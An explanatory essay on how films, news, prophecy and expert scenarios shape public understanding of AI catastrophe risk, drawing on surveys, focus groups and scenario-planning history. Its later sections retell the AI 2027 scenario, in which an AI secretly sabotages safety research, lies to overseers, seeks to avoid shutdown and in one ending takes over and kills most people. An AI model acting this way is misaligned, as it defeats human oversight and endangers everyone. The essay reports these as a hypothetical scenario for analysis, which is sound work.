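# Why people rely on films, media accounts and prophecy to picture AI catastrophe, and what this does to public understanding of risk

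## What films, popular accounts, prophecies and expert scenarios are

An AI catastrophe is a disaster for a whole society, or for the human species, that artificial intelligence causes or makes much worse. None has happened, so anyone who thinks about one has to rely on an account that somebody else invented, worked out or passed on. For most people that account is a film, a news story, a short video or a famous person's warning. Far fewer read the long documents in which researchers work through how such a disaster could happen. Writers on AI have complained for years that the public pictures the danger through films such as *The Terminator* and judges it badly as a result.

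### Five kinds of account

A *portrayal* is a fictional depiction of a technology in a film, television series, game or novel. Its maker has to hold an audience, and this affects what the machine looks like. Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, points out that science fiction tells dramas to human beings and does not assess technology. Its AI characters are human-like or autonomous because the drama requires it. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) adds the practical reason that film and television require bodies. Viewers easily identify with the robots in the series *Westworld* because human actors play them.

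A *popularisation* is a simplified account of expert knowledge for a general audience, such as a news story, a documentary or an explanatory video. Unlike a screenwriter, its author is expected to be accurate, but often borrows images from films. *Science fiction fears?* (Hughes and Kitzinger, 2008) reports that, over six months, references to fiction appeared in 9% of British press articles about genetically modified crops, 13% of those about human genetics and 26% of those about nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules.

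A *prophecy* is a prediction that rests on the authority of whoever makes it, and usually nobody can check whether it came true. It need not be religious. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policymakers on the prospect of machines far more intelligent than people, gives "Celebrated Scientists: The End is Nigh!" as the typical headline. Readers learn from it that famous scientists are worried, but not what they expect to happen, by when, or why. The scientists may have had good reasons, but by leaving them out, the headline writer presents their argument as a prophecy.

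A *forecast* gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date, and anyone can score it afterwards. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event did not happen, a forecaster who gave it 90% scores 0.81, and one who gave it 10% scores 0.01. A single result proves little, since unlikely things do happen, but a hundred results make a track record. Nobody could score a forecast of human extinction if the extinction happened.

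A *scenario* is a reasoned account of how events could unfold from stated assumptions, which its author wants readers to examine before they believe it. The classic definition, from Kahn's *The Use of Scenarios* (1967), is "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". One example is *AI 2027*, a 2025 narrative by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

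| | Who makes it | What counts as success | Does the author state assumptions? | Can anyone show it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrayal | Screenwriters, novelists, game designers | The audience stays to the end | No | No, since it makes no claim about the real world |
| Popularisation | Journalists, documentary makers, video presenters | Lay people follow it and keep reading or watching | Seldom; they are often the first thing to go | Yes, by comparison with the expert work behind it |
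| Prophecy | Anyone whose word carries weight with listeners | Listeners believe it or act on it | Seldom; the speaker's standing takes their place | Seldom, since the event or the date is vague |
| Forecast | Researchers, professional and amateur forecasters | Accuracy over many questions | Sometimes; a bare number can hide them | Yes, once the date has passed |
| Scenario | Analysts, planners, researchers | Readers test the steps and prepare for more than one future | Yes | Rarely by events alone; a critic can attack an assumption or a step |

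The categories are less distinct than they appear in the table. Specialists disagree even on what a scenario is, and *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) traces complaints about the confusion back to 1991. The longest-running disagreement is over whether scenarios should be given probabilities. Kahn insisted that a scenario "is not used as a predictive device", and most planners since have refused to assign probabilities because they fear that managers would prepare only for the most likely scenario. Millett (2009), after more than a hundred scenario projects, disagrees in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*. In Millett's experience, teams come to favour the future they find most interesting anyway, and having to assign a probability makes them explain why they believe it.

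The Battelle research institute, Millett's former employer, used a method that produced both a set of scenarios and a conditional forecast. Its analysts listed up to 24 factors that bore on a question, gave each factor two to four possible outcomes, and assigned every outcome a starting probability. They then judged how much each outcome would raise or lower the chance of every other. A program used those judgments to determine which outcomes occurred, and ranked the resulting combinations by how often they came up.

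A scenario without numbers shares a weakness with prophecy, because its author can always say it was never a prediction if events go another way. Its stated assumptions make up for this, because a reader can dispute them without disputing the author's standing.

### Existential risk, misalignment and risk perception

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Loss of control matters for AI because people could survive but never again be able to decide anything important.

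*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. A misaligned system need not hate anyone. Eden reports that nearly all careful writers on superintelligence reject the robot uprising as fantasy and think the danger lies in a machine's indifference to people.

*Risk perception* is how likely and how bad people judge a danger to be, which may differ from how likely and how bad it is. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain for *Scary Robots* (2019). Of these, 30% thought it likely that AI would make computers "more powerful than us", and 45% were concerned by the idea. Both figures are valid measurements of risk perception whatever the true chance is.

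### Machine revolts on stage and screen

Stories of artificial servants are far older than computers. In Homer's *Iliad*, golden attendants with minds and voices faithfully serve the god Hephaestus. The Royal Society's report takes Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) as the model for later stories in which the creation turns on its maker, although Shelley's creature is flesh, not machinery.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) moved the revolt into a factory. The firm Rossum's Universal Robots makes workers out of synthetic flesh and sells them worldwide. The robots rebel and kill everyone except a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. The play gave English the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. By 1923 the play had been translated into thirty languages. Čapek had meant it partly as a comedy and was disappointed that critics found it so bleak.

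Cold War film-makers put the rebellious machine in charge of nuclear weapons. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States hands control of its missiles to a computer, which joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and rules by threatening to fire them. The computer in *WarGames* (1983) has no malice. A teenager begins what he thinks is a game, and the computer nearly starts a real war because it does not distinguish playing from fighting, which is closer to misalignment than to revolt. In *The Terminator* (1984), the machine is malicious again. Skynet, a defence network, starts a nuclear war to destroy humanity, then sends a killer in human form back in time to prevent the birth of the man who will lead the survivors.

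In a 2019 survey by the German computing society, 76% of respondents knew the Terminator by name, more than knew any other fictional AI (Hermann 2020, *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Science-Fiction*). Stories in which machines revolt are mostly Western, though. *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the press release for a Royal Society report, contrasts the Terminator with Japanese fiction, where the machine is more often a friend or a tool, like the robot cat Doraemon.

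### Scenario planning from RAND to Shell

Scenario planning also began with nuclear war, and it took its name from the cinema. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, wrote short imaginary accounts of how a nuclear war might start, spread or stop. Kahn spent time with film people in Southern California, and one of them, Leo Rosten, suggested calling these exercises "scenarios", according to Art Kleiner's *The man who saw the future* (strategy+business, 2003). Stanley Kubrick, another member of this circle, used Kahn as a model for Dr. Strangelove.

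Kahn's case for using scenarios applies closely to AI. He argued that scenarios can substitute for case histories where real cases are scarce. They also force analysts to work through details that abstract discussion skips, and they show where a decision could change the course of events. Kahn answered the charge that only a paranoid mind could think up such plots by saying that a planner's job is to study the many ways things go wrong.

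The idea entered business through the oil company Shell. In 1967, according to the archival history *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), the Shell planners Pierre Wack and Ted Newland joined an exercise that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute, his own think tank. The participants produced two futures for the year 2000, one of free trade and steady growth, the other of protectionism and heavy state control. Wack and his colleagues later changed Kahn's method by describing alternative end states, with less attention to the step-by-step paths Kahn had described. Wack complained that forecasts fail when a company needs them most. *Three decades of scenario planning in Shell* (2005) explains that this happens because forecasters usually assume tomorrow will be much like today.

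Shell's reputation for foresight rests on a warning about oil prices. In Kleiner's telling, Wack's team told managers during 1972 and early 1973 that oil could rise from $2 a barrel to as much as $10. By 1975 it had reached $13. *Ghost in a Shell* is more skeptical, and treats the story as a legend that Wack and his disciples helped to spread. The legend also omits how Shell used its scenarios outside the company. Evidence from Shell's archives shows that it circulated early scenarios to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, and later ones to promote a future in which oil companies still had a leading part. An expert scenario can therefore also be advocacy, and readers have at least a chance of noticing this when they can see its assumptions.

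### The complaint and its three parts

Two camps complain about films, for nearly opposite reasons. Writers on AI safety, the field that tries to stop powerful AI systems from doing serious harm, complain that films make a serious danger look silly. Emilia Javorsky works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she recalls that when the institute first talked about AI risk, every article on its work "had a Terminator in it". Eden explains that this annoys people in the field because critics attack the plot of a film and believe they have refuted the hypothesis.

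The other camp thinks films make a doubtful danger seem more credible, or distract from harms AI is already causing. *Orga is not Mecha* (Heffernan, 2023) traces the idea of AI as an existential risk to fiction that people took literally. Cave and colleagues make the milder point that someone who imagines AI as a robot may worry about armed machines and overlook algorithmic bias, the unfair treatment of some groups by automated decisions. Both camps can agree that the public relies on films, and each could be right about some viewers, but they cannot both be right about the average effect on how seriously people take the danger.

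It helps to break the slogan into claims that a researcher could test one at a time.

1. People draw on films when they think about AI. To test this, ask open questions and count what comes up.
2. They do so in place of better sources. This takes a record of what else they use, and of which source wins when two conflict.
3. Films distort their judgment of risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, calls the underlying mistake a generalisation from fictional evidence. Testing for it takes a comparison of people who have and have not seen a film, and also a standard of undistorted judgment.

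That standard is hard to establish because experts differ widely about what AI could do, as Cave and colleagues acknowledge. An experimenter can show that a film changed people's estimates without knowing whether it made them less accurate, since the film may have frightened people who had been too calm.

The main doubters are researchers who study audiences. Hughes and Kitzinger, media scholars at Cardiff University, object that much academic writing on science fiction claims the genre influences the public without consulting any members of the public. UWE Bristol's *Do science fiction films teach us about science?* also finds few studies of adult cinemagoers. So Hughes and Kitzinger ran 20 focus groups with 133 people in England and Wales to study how they used fiction when discussing GM crops, stem cell research and cloning, and nanotechnology.

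People drew on fiction, naming more than 40 books and films, but they less often used it in place of other sources. On cloning and GM crops they relied mainly on the news, and when they argued that a frightening story could come true, they cited real events such as the thalidomide disaster or the invasion of Iraq. Nanotechnology was the one topic for which fiction was often the first source they could recall, and sometimes the only one.

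The findings went against the complaint about distortion. The groups worried least about nanotechnology, which had the strongest ties to science fiction, and most about GM crops, for which they could hardly name a relevant film even when asked. Some participants used the word "Frankenfoods" to make fun of fears about GM crops. Participants also tended to find the hopeful side of science fiction realistic and the horrors laughable.

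This is good evidence that referring to a film does not mean believing it, but weaker evidence that films have no effect. The comparison covers only three technologies, and GM food differs from nanotechnology in many other ways, such as being something people eat. Hughes and Kitzinger also warn that participants may have been presenting themselves as sophisticated viewers. The study did not cover AI, which most resembles cloning because it has many films and heavy news coverage. When people discussed cloning, they drew on both films and news, and often had to argue themselves out of the ideas they took from films.

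One of the 20 groups did fit the stereotype. Its members had never heard of stem cell research, believed that a clone would think and even blink in time with the original, and were unsure whether one film told a true story. After the researcher explained the science, they concluded that fiction had misled them, and one of them blamed scientists for not explaining themselves: "all we're getting is all these cloning films that will educate us".

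## How much people draw on films when they think about AI

How much people seem to draw on films when they think about AI depends heavily on how researchers ask. In one American survey, about one person in ten named a work of science fiction when asked what AI brought to mind. When questionnaires listed films or entertainment among sources of information about AI, between 30% and 46% of people ticked them. In long interviews with students in Budapest, five out of six mentioned science fiction unprompted. These figures are compatible because people can know or cite a film without learning from it or believing it.

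### Where people say they learn about AI

The largest survey, reported in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021), covered 10,005 members of online panels in eight countries, including Australia and Nigeria, in July 2019. Films and television shows came third among the sources people named, just behind social media and television reports. Only 13% mentioned their own use of products that contain AI.

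In the United States, almost as many people drew on entertainment media as on the news for their ideas about AI. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 people in spring 2020 for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, using quotas to match the census on age, education and gender. Respondents could tick several sources, and 572 ticked the news, 560 entertainment media, 475 social sources and 59 something else.

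In Poland films mattered less. The polling company Ipsos interviewed a representative sample of 1,008 people face to face in May 2023 for *Visions of AI in Popular Culture* (Bieńko, Cegliński and colleagues, 2023). Science fiction films and series came third there too, named by 30%, far behind the media at 56% but ahead of popular science books at 12%. Better-educated people named films more often, which does not fit the idea that people turn to films because they know nothing else.

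| | Eight countries, 2019 | United States, 2020 | Poland, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, series or other entertainment | 40% | 46% | 30% |
| News media | 42% television reports, 32% magazine or online articles | 47% | 56% |
| Other people | 45% social media, 31% family and friends | 39% "social sources" | 35% friends, 15% social media posts |

The lower Polish figure in the top row does not prove that films are losing influence, because the countries and the wording differ, and the American category included video games. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of opinion research, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that results in this field depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing.

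The complaint about films is that people use them in place of better sources, so it matters how many people name no other source. Nader and colleagues write that most people had more than one source, but their totals make this doubtful. The 1,222 respondents ticked 1,666 sources in total. If everyone ticked at least one, at most 444 people ticked two or more, so at least 116 of the 560 who ticked entertainment ticked nothing else. That is about a tenth of the sample, and the true number could be much higher. Anyone can get the exact number from the raw responses, which Baker, Scott and Toprac (2021) put in a public archive.

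### What comes to mind first

A list of options reminds people of sources they might not have thought of, and an open question avoids this. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a March 2020 survey in which the polling organisation NORC asked a representative sample of 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI.

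Science fiction came up in 11% of the answers. Only 35 people, fewer than 2%, named the Terminator or Skynet, and 56 mentioned the end of the world or a machine takeover. Far more people, 48%, gave general technology answers such as "computers" or "robots". People who watched a lot of science fiction were more likely to mention it, and people who followed technology news were less likely to.

Nader and colleagues got a similar result when they asked people for a single word about AI. About 11% named a future technology, often a fictional one such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

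How important films look in these figures depends mostly on how the answer "robot" is counted. It was the most common answer in both surveys, given by 29% of respondents in Brewer and colleagues' survey and 37% in Nader and colleagues'. Someone who says "robot" may be picturing C-3PO from *Star Wars* or an arm that welds car doors. Films supplied the first association for well over a third of Americans in 2020 if every robot counts as a film image, but only about a tenth if the count is limited to titles and characters.

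### Do people who find films realistic expect a takeover?

Nader and colleagues also asked people whether entertainment media represent AI realistically, and compared those who agreed with those who disagreed. Two of their results are easy to misread.

The larger difference was in whether people thought they could form an affectionate relationship with an AI. Among those who found screen AI realistic and had a definite view, 153 said they could and 208 said they could not (42% yes). Among those who found it unrealistic, 23 said they could and 126 said they could not (15% yes). Nader and colleagues write that people who found screen AI realistic were nearly four times more likely to say yes, but by these counts they were only about 2.7 times as likely.

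The figure of four is an *odds ratio*. Odds are the number of people who said yes divided by the number who said no. The odds here are 153/208, or 0.74, and 23/126, or 0.18, and the first is about four times the second. When few people say yes, an odds ratio is almost the same as a ratio of proportions. For example, 2% against 1% gives an odds ratio of 2.02. When many people say yes, the odds ratio is much further from 1 than the ratio of proportions, so readers who confuse the two will overestimate the difference.

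People who found AI on screen realistic were slightly more likely to say that AI can take over the world. Of the 455 who found it realistic, 108 (24%) said so, compared with 33 (19%) of the 175 who found it unrealistic, an odds ratio of 1.3.

The published p-value is 0.005, which would mean that if the two beliefs were unrelated, chance would produce a result at least this strong in only one sample in 200. But a chi-square test, the usual test for tables of counts, gives a p-value of about 0.19 on those four numbers alone. Chance would then produce a gap at least this large in roughly one sample in five, so the four numbers are not good evidence that the beliefs are related.

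The likely explanation is that the test included people who answered "neither". Nader and colleagues say they condensed their scales to agree, neither and disagree, but the published table omits the middle group. Subtracting the people who agreed or disagreed from the survey's totals gives the size of that group, assuming that everyone answered.

| Do entertainment media represent AI realistically? | People | AI can take over the world | AI can replace human jobs | AI can run surveillance on people |
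|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 455 | 108 (24%) | 247 (54%) | 207 (45%) |
| Neither | 592 | 87 (15%) | 257 (43%) | 221 (37%) |
| Disagree | 175 | 33 (19%) | 120 (69%) | 104 (59%) |

A test on all three rows gives a p-value of about 0.001, so the middle group can account for a significant result, though not for the exact figure. The question asked people to tick everything AI can do, and the undecided people in the middle group ticked fewer options. They were the least likely to say that AI can take over the world, but also the least likely to tick jobs or surveillance. The low p-value is probably due more to them than to any difference between people who believe films and people who do not.

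This survey gives very little reason to think that people who find on-screen portrayals of AI realistic are more likely to expect an AI takeover. People who named entertainment as a source of information were no more likely to expect one either. There is stronger evidence that people who find these portrayals unrealistic are more likely to think AI can replace workers.

Some 57% of respondents called the AI in the series *Black Mirror* realistic, compared with 35% for the Terminator films. In focus groups that Nader and colleagues held at the University of Texas, only one participant thought a doomsday was realistic, and that participant expected it to look nothing like a film. The participant imagined that an AI that was brilliant in one respect and stupid in another would destroy the world by accident while optimising some product, which is close to what researchers mean by misalignment.

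### Science fiction viewers and support for AI

The University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors* (2020) reports that 67% of frequent viewers of science fiction in the NORC survey wanted more done to develop AI, compared with 55% of people who did not watch it. If films made people fear AI, support should be lower among frequent viewers.

Much of that gap seems to reflect who watches science fiction. Once Brewer and colleagues adjusted for education, income, gender, deference to scientists and other differences, viewing no longer significantly predicted support for AI. NORC questioned 1,205 of the same people again that autumn, and viewing did not predict any change in their support either. But if watching science fiction makes people defer more to scientists, adjusting for deference could hide part of the films' effect.

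Watching science fiction did matter among people who followed technology news closely. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), the model predicted support of 2.89 for those who watched it regularly and 2.30 for those who watched none. Among people who ignored technology news, viewers and non-viewers hardly differed. Brewer and colleagues suspect that mostly favourable news coverage leads fans to take science fiction's friendly machines seriously and dismiss its menacing ones.

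Talking about technology had the opposite effect. Among regular viewers, predicted support was 2.65 for people who never talked about technology and 1.77 for people who talked about it often, perhaps because people find a murderous computer more interesting to discuss than a helpful one. These effects were small, since the three combinations that Brewer and colleagues tested explained, in total, less than one percentage point of the variation in attitudes.

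Of the 300 Poles who said they learned about AI from science fiction films and series, 24% had a negative attitude to it, compared with 33% of the whole sample. Bieńko and colleagues conclude that films help people develop a better attitude to AI, but their data cannot support this because they did not adjust for education. Better-educated Poles were both more likely to name films and more favourable to AI.

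Neither study establishes what fans think about catastrophe, because a fan may want more AI research and still expect disaster. In mid-2023, the research group Sentience Institute asked American adults about AI risk and the moral standing of AIs. Exposure to stories about AI was among the most consistent predictors of their answers, along with age, gender, politics and religion, but this too is a correlation.

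### Sixty interviews in Budapest

Questionnaires record that a person named a film, but rarely how they used it. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) examined this through 30- to 60-minute interviews with 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied STEM subjects or worked in IT. Half the students were interviewed between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the other half between October 2024 and February 2025.

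Vicsek and Pinter separated what people can imagine from what they expect. They asked each student to describe a very negative future involving AI and robots and a positive one, however unlikely. In another part of the interview, they asked what the student thought would really happen.

Students drew on films to describe negative futures. Fifty of the 60 mentioned science fiction unprompted at some point, although only 15 said they liked the genre. About a third named a film instead of describing the future they imagined. Asked about a bad future, one student replied, "Like the Matrix!"

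When students imagined positive futures, they hoped for better healthcare or for machines to take over dangerous jobs, but said little about how such a society would work. The main theme was ease, with robots that cook, clean and wash the dishes. Students hardly mentioned positive science fiction, apart from a few references to *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*.

Vicsek and Pinter use the term *imagination gap* for people's ability to describe bad AI futures in detail but good ones only vaguely. In the bad futures students described, society was overturned, while the good ones resembled the present with better appliances. More than half of the students said the negative future was easier to talk about. Some said the opposite, but one explained that a positive future was easier to imagine because it was the one the student wanted.

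Vicsek and Pinter argue that people who would like to describe a good future with AI have little to work with, because films provide many plots for disaster and almost none for success. They worry that public debate will then be limited to which harms to prevent. As a remedy, they propose *backcasting*, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and works backwards to the steps that would lead there.

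The interviews are better evidence of the gap than of its cause, because all the students grew up with the same films and there is no comparison group. Disasters may also be easier stories to tell, for both screenwriters and students. One student said that a bad future has more potential for drama than one in which everybody is happy. The students were also asked for a very negative future with robots in it, which is already close to a film plot.

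When discussing what would really happen, most students doubted that films were a reliable guide. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. Most of the others thought it contained some truth, much exaggerated. When they accepted that such a disaster could happen, they typically placed it 100 to 200 years away, well beyond the 50 to 100 years the interviewers had asked about. This is *temporal distancing*, in which people accept that a danger is possible but place it so far in the future that they see no need to act now.

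A few students found the films' portrayals of AI so relentlessly negative that they became more favourable to it, which Vicsek and Pinter call a *boomerang effect*. They add that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a science fiction plot. They infer this from the interviews and did not measure it, though AI safety writers have long complained of the same thing.

If temporal distancing and the boomerang effect are common, films could make people calmer about AI while leaving them with many images of AI revolt. A sample of sixty students in one city is not enough to show how common these effects are.

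### Mention, influence and cause

Eight of the 60 students said that science fiction had not influenced them, though seven of those eight had mentioned it unprompted. They may still have been right, because people can mention science fiction without being influenced by it.

Asking people about their influences or sources measures what they believe about their own minds and are willing to tell a stranger. Few people can remember where they first came across the idea of a machine revolt, and it may not have been in a film. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it", one student said. Others knew the takeover plot from friends or internet jokes.

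Counting mentions measures how readily a reference comes to mind, without relying on people to remember where an idea came from. But people refer to things for many reasons, and a researcher counting mentions of a takeover would count both of these comments. One American told Kelley and colleagues that anybody who watches films should know that AI "ALWAYS ends badly". An Australian wrote "Machines taking over humans!!", added a smiley and then turned, "on a serious note", to what AI can do.

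A high number on either measure would not show that films cause beliefs about AI. Nader and colleagues suggest that people learn from the portrayals they judge to be realistic, but it is just as plausible that people find *Her* realistic because they already think they could grow fond of a machine. An interest in technology could also lead people both to watch science fiction and to support AI, even if neither affects the other.

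Comparisons between viewers and non-viewers can also miss a real effect. In a 2016 CBS poll that Kelley and colleagues cite, only 19% of respondents had seen none of a list of AI films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. If even those people know the plots from jokes and conversation, films could have changed how everyone pictures AI without creating a difference between the two groups. The null result from Brewer and colleagues is good evidence that watching more science fiction does little to turn people against AI, but weak evidence about how decades of such films have affected the culture. To isolate the effect of particular material, researchers have to assign people to it at random, as in Young and Carpenter's survey experiment on "killer robots".

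### Competition from personal experience

The surveys of where people get their ideas about AI date from 2019 to 2023, when most people had never used a system like ChatGPT. Across the countries in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), the share of people who had ever used such a system rose from 40% to 61% in a year, and weekly use rose from 18% to 34%. In the United States, 47% of adults told Pew Research Center (2025) that they had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 27% who told NORC in 2020 that they had heard a lot. USC's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025), another American survey, reports that direct experience of AI influences opinion more than demographic differences do.

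Vicsek and Pinter found that the students they interviewed in 2024 and 2025 relied less on films than those they interviewed in 2021 and 2022. Many of the earlier students had encountered nothing more advanced than Siri, which they did not regard as real AI, and science fiction was often their main resource for thinking about the future. By the later interviews, many students had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and students talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. The earlier students had also often assumed that AI would not produce real art in the foreseeable future, if ever, but this assumption had largely disappeared by the later interviews. Vicsek and Pinter do not count film references separately for the two periods, so the size of the shift is unknown.

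Americans may have moved the same way. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), the largest group of definitions from the public (132) described AI as a system that analyses large amounts of information to find patterns and make predictions. That description is very different from "robot", although asking for a definition invites a more careful answer than asking for the first word that comes to mind.

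Using AI does not always make films less believable. Some of the later students felt that ChatGPT had exposed the exaggerations of science fiction, but others thought it partly confirmed the films and wondered what would follow if a machine could already talk this well. Using AI also did little to close the imagination gap. Students who had used it drew on that experience when they described a good future, but they mostly imagined extensions of the tools they already knew.

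## What an expert scenario contains that a film plot leaves out

In *The Terminator*, a soldier from the future explains the end of civilisation in a few lines of dialogue: a defence computer "got smart", saw all people as a threat and decided to exterminate them. Most of an expert scenario covers what the soldier leaves out, including who built the machine, why anyone trusted it, what warnings people had and when they could still have stopped.

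### How to build a scenario

Methods vary, but most analysts choose a question, list the forces that will drive the answer, state their assumptions and work out the consequences step by step. Where the outcome is uncertain, they split the story into branches and name signs that would show which branch is coming true. Some attach probabilities, while others decline to. *AI 2027* (2025) is a good example because the AI Futures Project has described how it did most of this, including the parts it is less happy with.

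Five people wrote the scenario. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written internal reports at OpenAI on how a race to human-level AI might unfold, and left because he thought the company was acting recklessly. Eli Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen had done AI safety research and founded a policy group, and Romeo Dean was a Harvard student who forecast computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts, and the others credit him with "the fun parts of the story".

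The AI 2027 team asked what the next few years would look like if AI came to outperform people at every intellectual task. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says many people predicted some sort of AI takeover but nobody was working out what one would involve. The team wrote separate forecasts for the main driving forces: the growth of computing power, the date when AI can do all of a company's programming, the speed of progress after that, the goals an AI might acquire in training, and how well companies can protect their models from theft.

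Most of the story depends on AI speeding up AI research. The scenario expresses this speedup as a multiplier. At 1.5, a company improves its algorithms as much in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The scenario also assumes that better algorithms account for about half of AI progress, and that growth in computing power, which AI does not speed up, accounts for the rest. When the multiplier reaches 10, overall progress therefore runs at half of 10 plus half of 1, or about 5.5 times its normal speed.

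Readers can test assumptions like these. The research group METR measures AI's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can reliably complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. METR found that this horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. By March 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario, AI can handle programming tasks that would take a person years. But if the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow only about 54-fold in the 23 months between publication and that date, so a one-hour horizon would become less than two weeks of work. *AI 2027* states that its scenario depends on the doublings continuing to get faster, so readers who doubt this know where they disagree.

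Kokotajlo and colleagues worked out the steps by starting from the present and repeatedly asking "what would happen next" until they reached an ending. They threw the draft away and began again many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments or companies and respond to one another's moves, and took comments from more than 100 readers.

A scenario writer can't simply choose the most likely next event every time, Lifland told AXRP. Suppose a shocking event of some kind has a 3% chance of happening in any month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out every month, yet the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three. Lifland's team tried to include a realistic number of surprises, but he thinks the scenario probably still has too few.

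### Two votes and two endings

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. Chinese spies steal one of its models in February 2027. By September the newest model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, but it is misaligned because its training rewarded success at hard tasks and OpenBrain could check its honesty only in narrow areas. Its goals are to keep doing research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown, so it plans to build a successor that will serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's.

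In the scenario *AI 2027*, the company OpenBrain finds that its AI system, Agent-4, does better at some safety research when random noise disrupts its workings. This suggests, but does not prove, that Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. A whistleblower leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

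In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4's successor could perhaps stage a coup, but does not need to take the risk. It gives officials excellent advice, lobbies well and becomes indispensable. The AI Futures Project puts the last plausible chance of human control in December 2027, during a holiday season when the economy is booming and people are generally optimistic. AI then directs the building of a robot economy, and the American and Chinese systems agree on a joint successor under cover of a peace treaty. In mid-2030 that successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons, because people are in the way of its expansion.

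The "slowdown" ending starts from a 6–4 vote the other way, so two people changing their votes would switch the ending. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share thoughts, questions the copies separately and catches them telling contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down and trains a weaker model that has to reason in plain English, so people can read its plans. In the AI Futures Project's account of this ending, people stay alive and grow rich, but a small committee of executives and officials controls the most powerful AI in the world.

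Lifland gives several reasons for writing two endings. One was that a single ending might have made the team look more certain than it was. Another was to find out what success would require. The team tried to write a version in which people slow down for much longer, in case a few months is too little time to solve alignment, but could not make the politics believable.

### Dates, signs and critics

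The most common confusion about *AI 2027* is over its title. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, or *mode*, for the arrival of AI that can do essentially all human intellectual work. Their *medians*, the years by which they thought such AI was as likely as not to have arrived, ranged from 2028 to 2035, as Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in the notes. The two can easily differ. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 12% and 2030 10%, and spreads the rest thinly over later years, has a mode of 2027 and a median of 2030. The authors first mentioned their later medians only in a footnote, then moved the explanation to the foreword in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings.

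The project's own forecasters disagreed about when AI would surpass the best programmers. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, expected this to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. Experts outside the project disagree even more widely.

The scenario AI 2027 made predictions that could be checked, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares those for 2025 with what happened. Measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted speed. The best score on a standard test of fixing software bugs was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. The overall score depends on the averaging method. The mean across all 15 predictions is 75%, but nearly half of them concern computing power, so the authors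 preferred to average by category.

Progress on AI's contribution to research was also behind the forecast, but mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, as one member explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts. One reader of the grading asked how anyone could grade OpenBrain's lead over its rivals when the authors never said which real company was ahead. Another objection was that "frequently updated" models could mean updates every day or every few months.

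After 2025 the forecasts changed direction and moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November 2026 the project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Forecasters who follow the evidence should revise their dates in both directions, but these revisions are large enough that nobody should treat the year as the scenario's main contribution.

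Another criticism is that such a detailed story is almost certain to be wrong, since a long chain of steps is less likely than any one of them. Lifland agrees about the details. The team forced itself to choose specific goals for Agent-4 and gave that choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He argues that the real future will also contain many details that nobody would have thought likely, and that a concrete story gives critics something to correct. These are fair reasons to include the details, but the details readers remember best, such as the germ attack, are among the least reliable.

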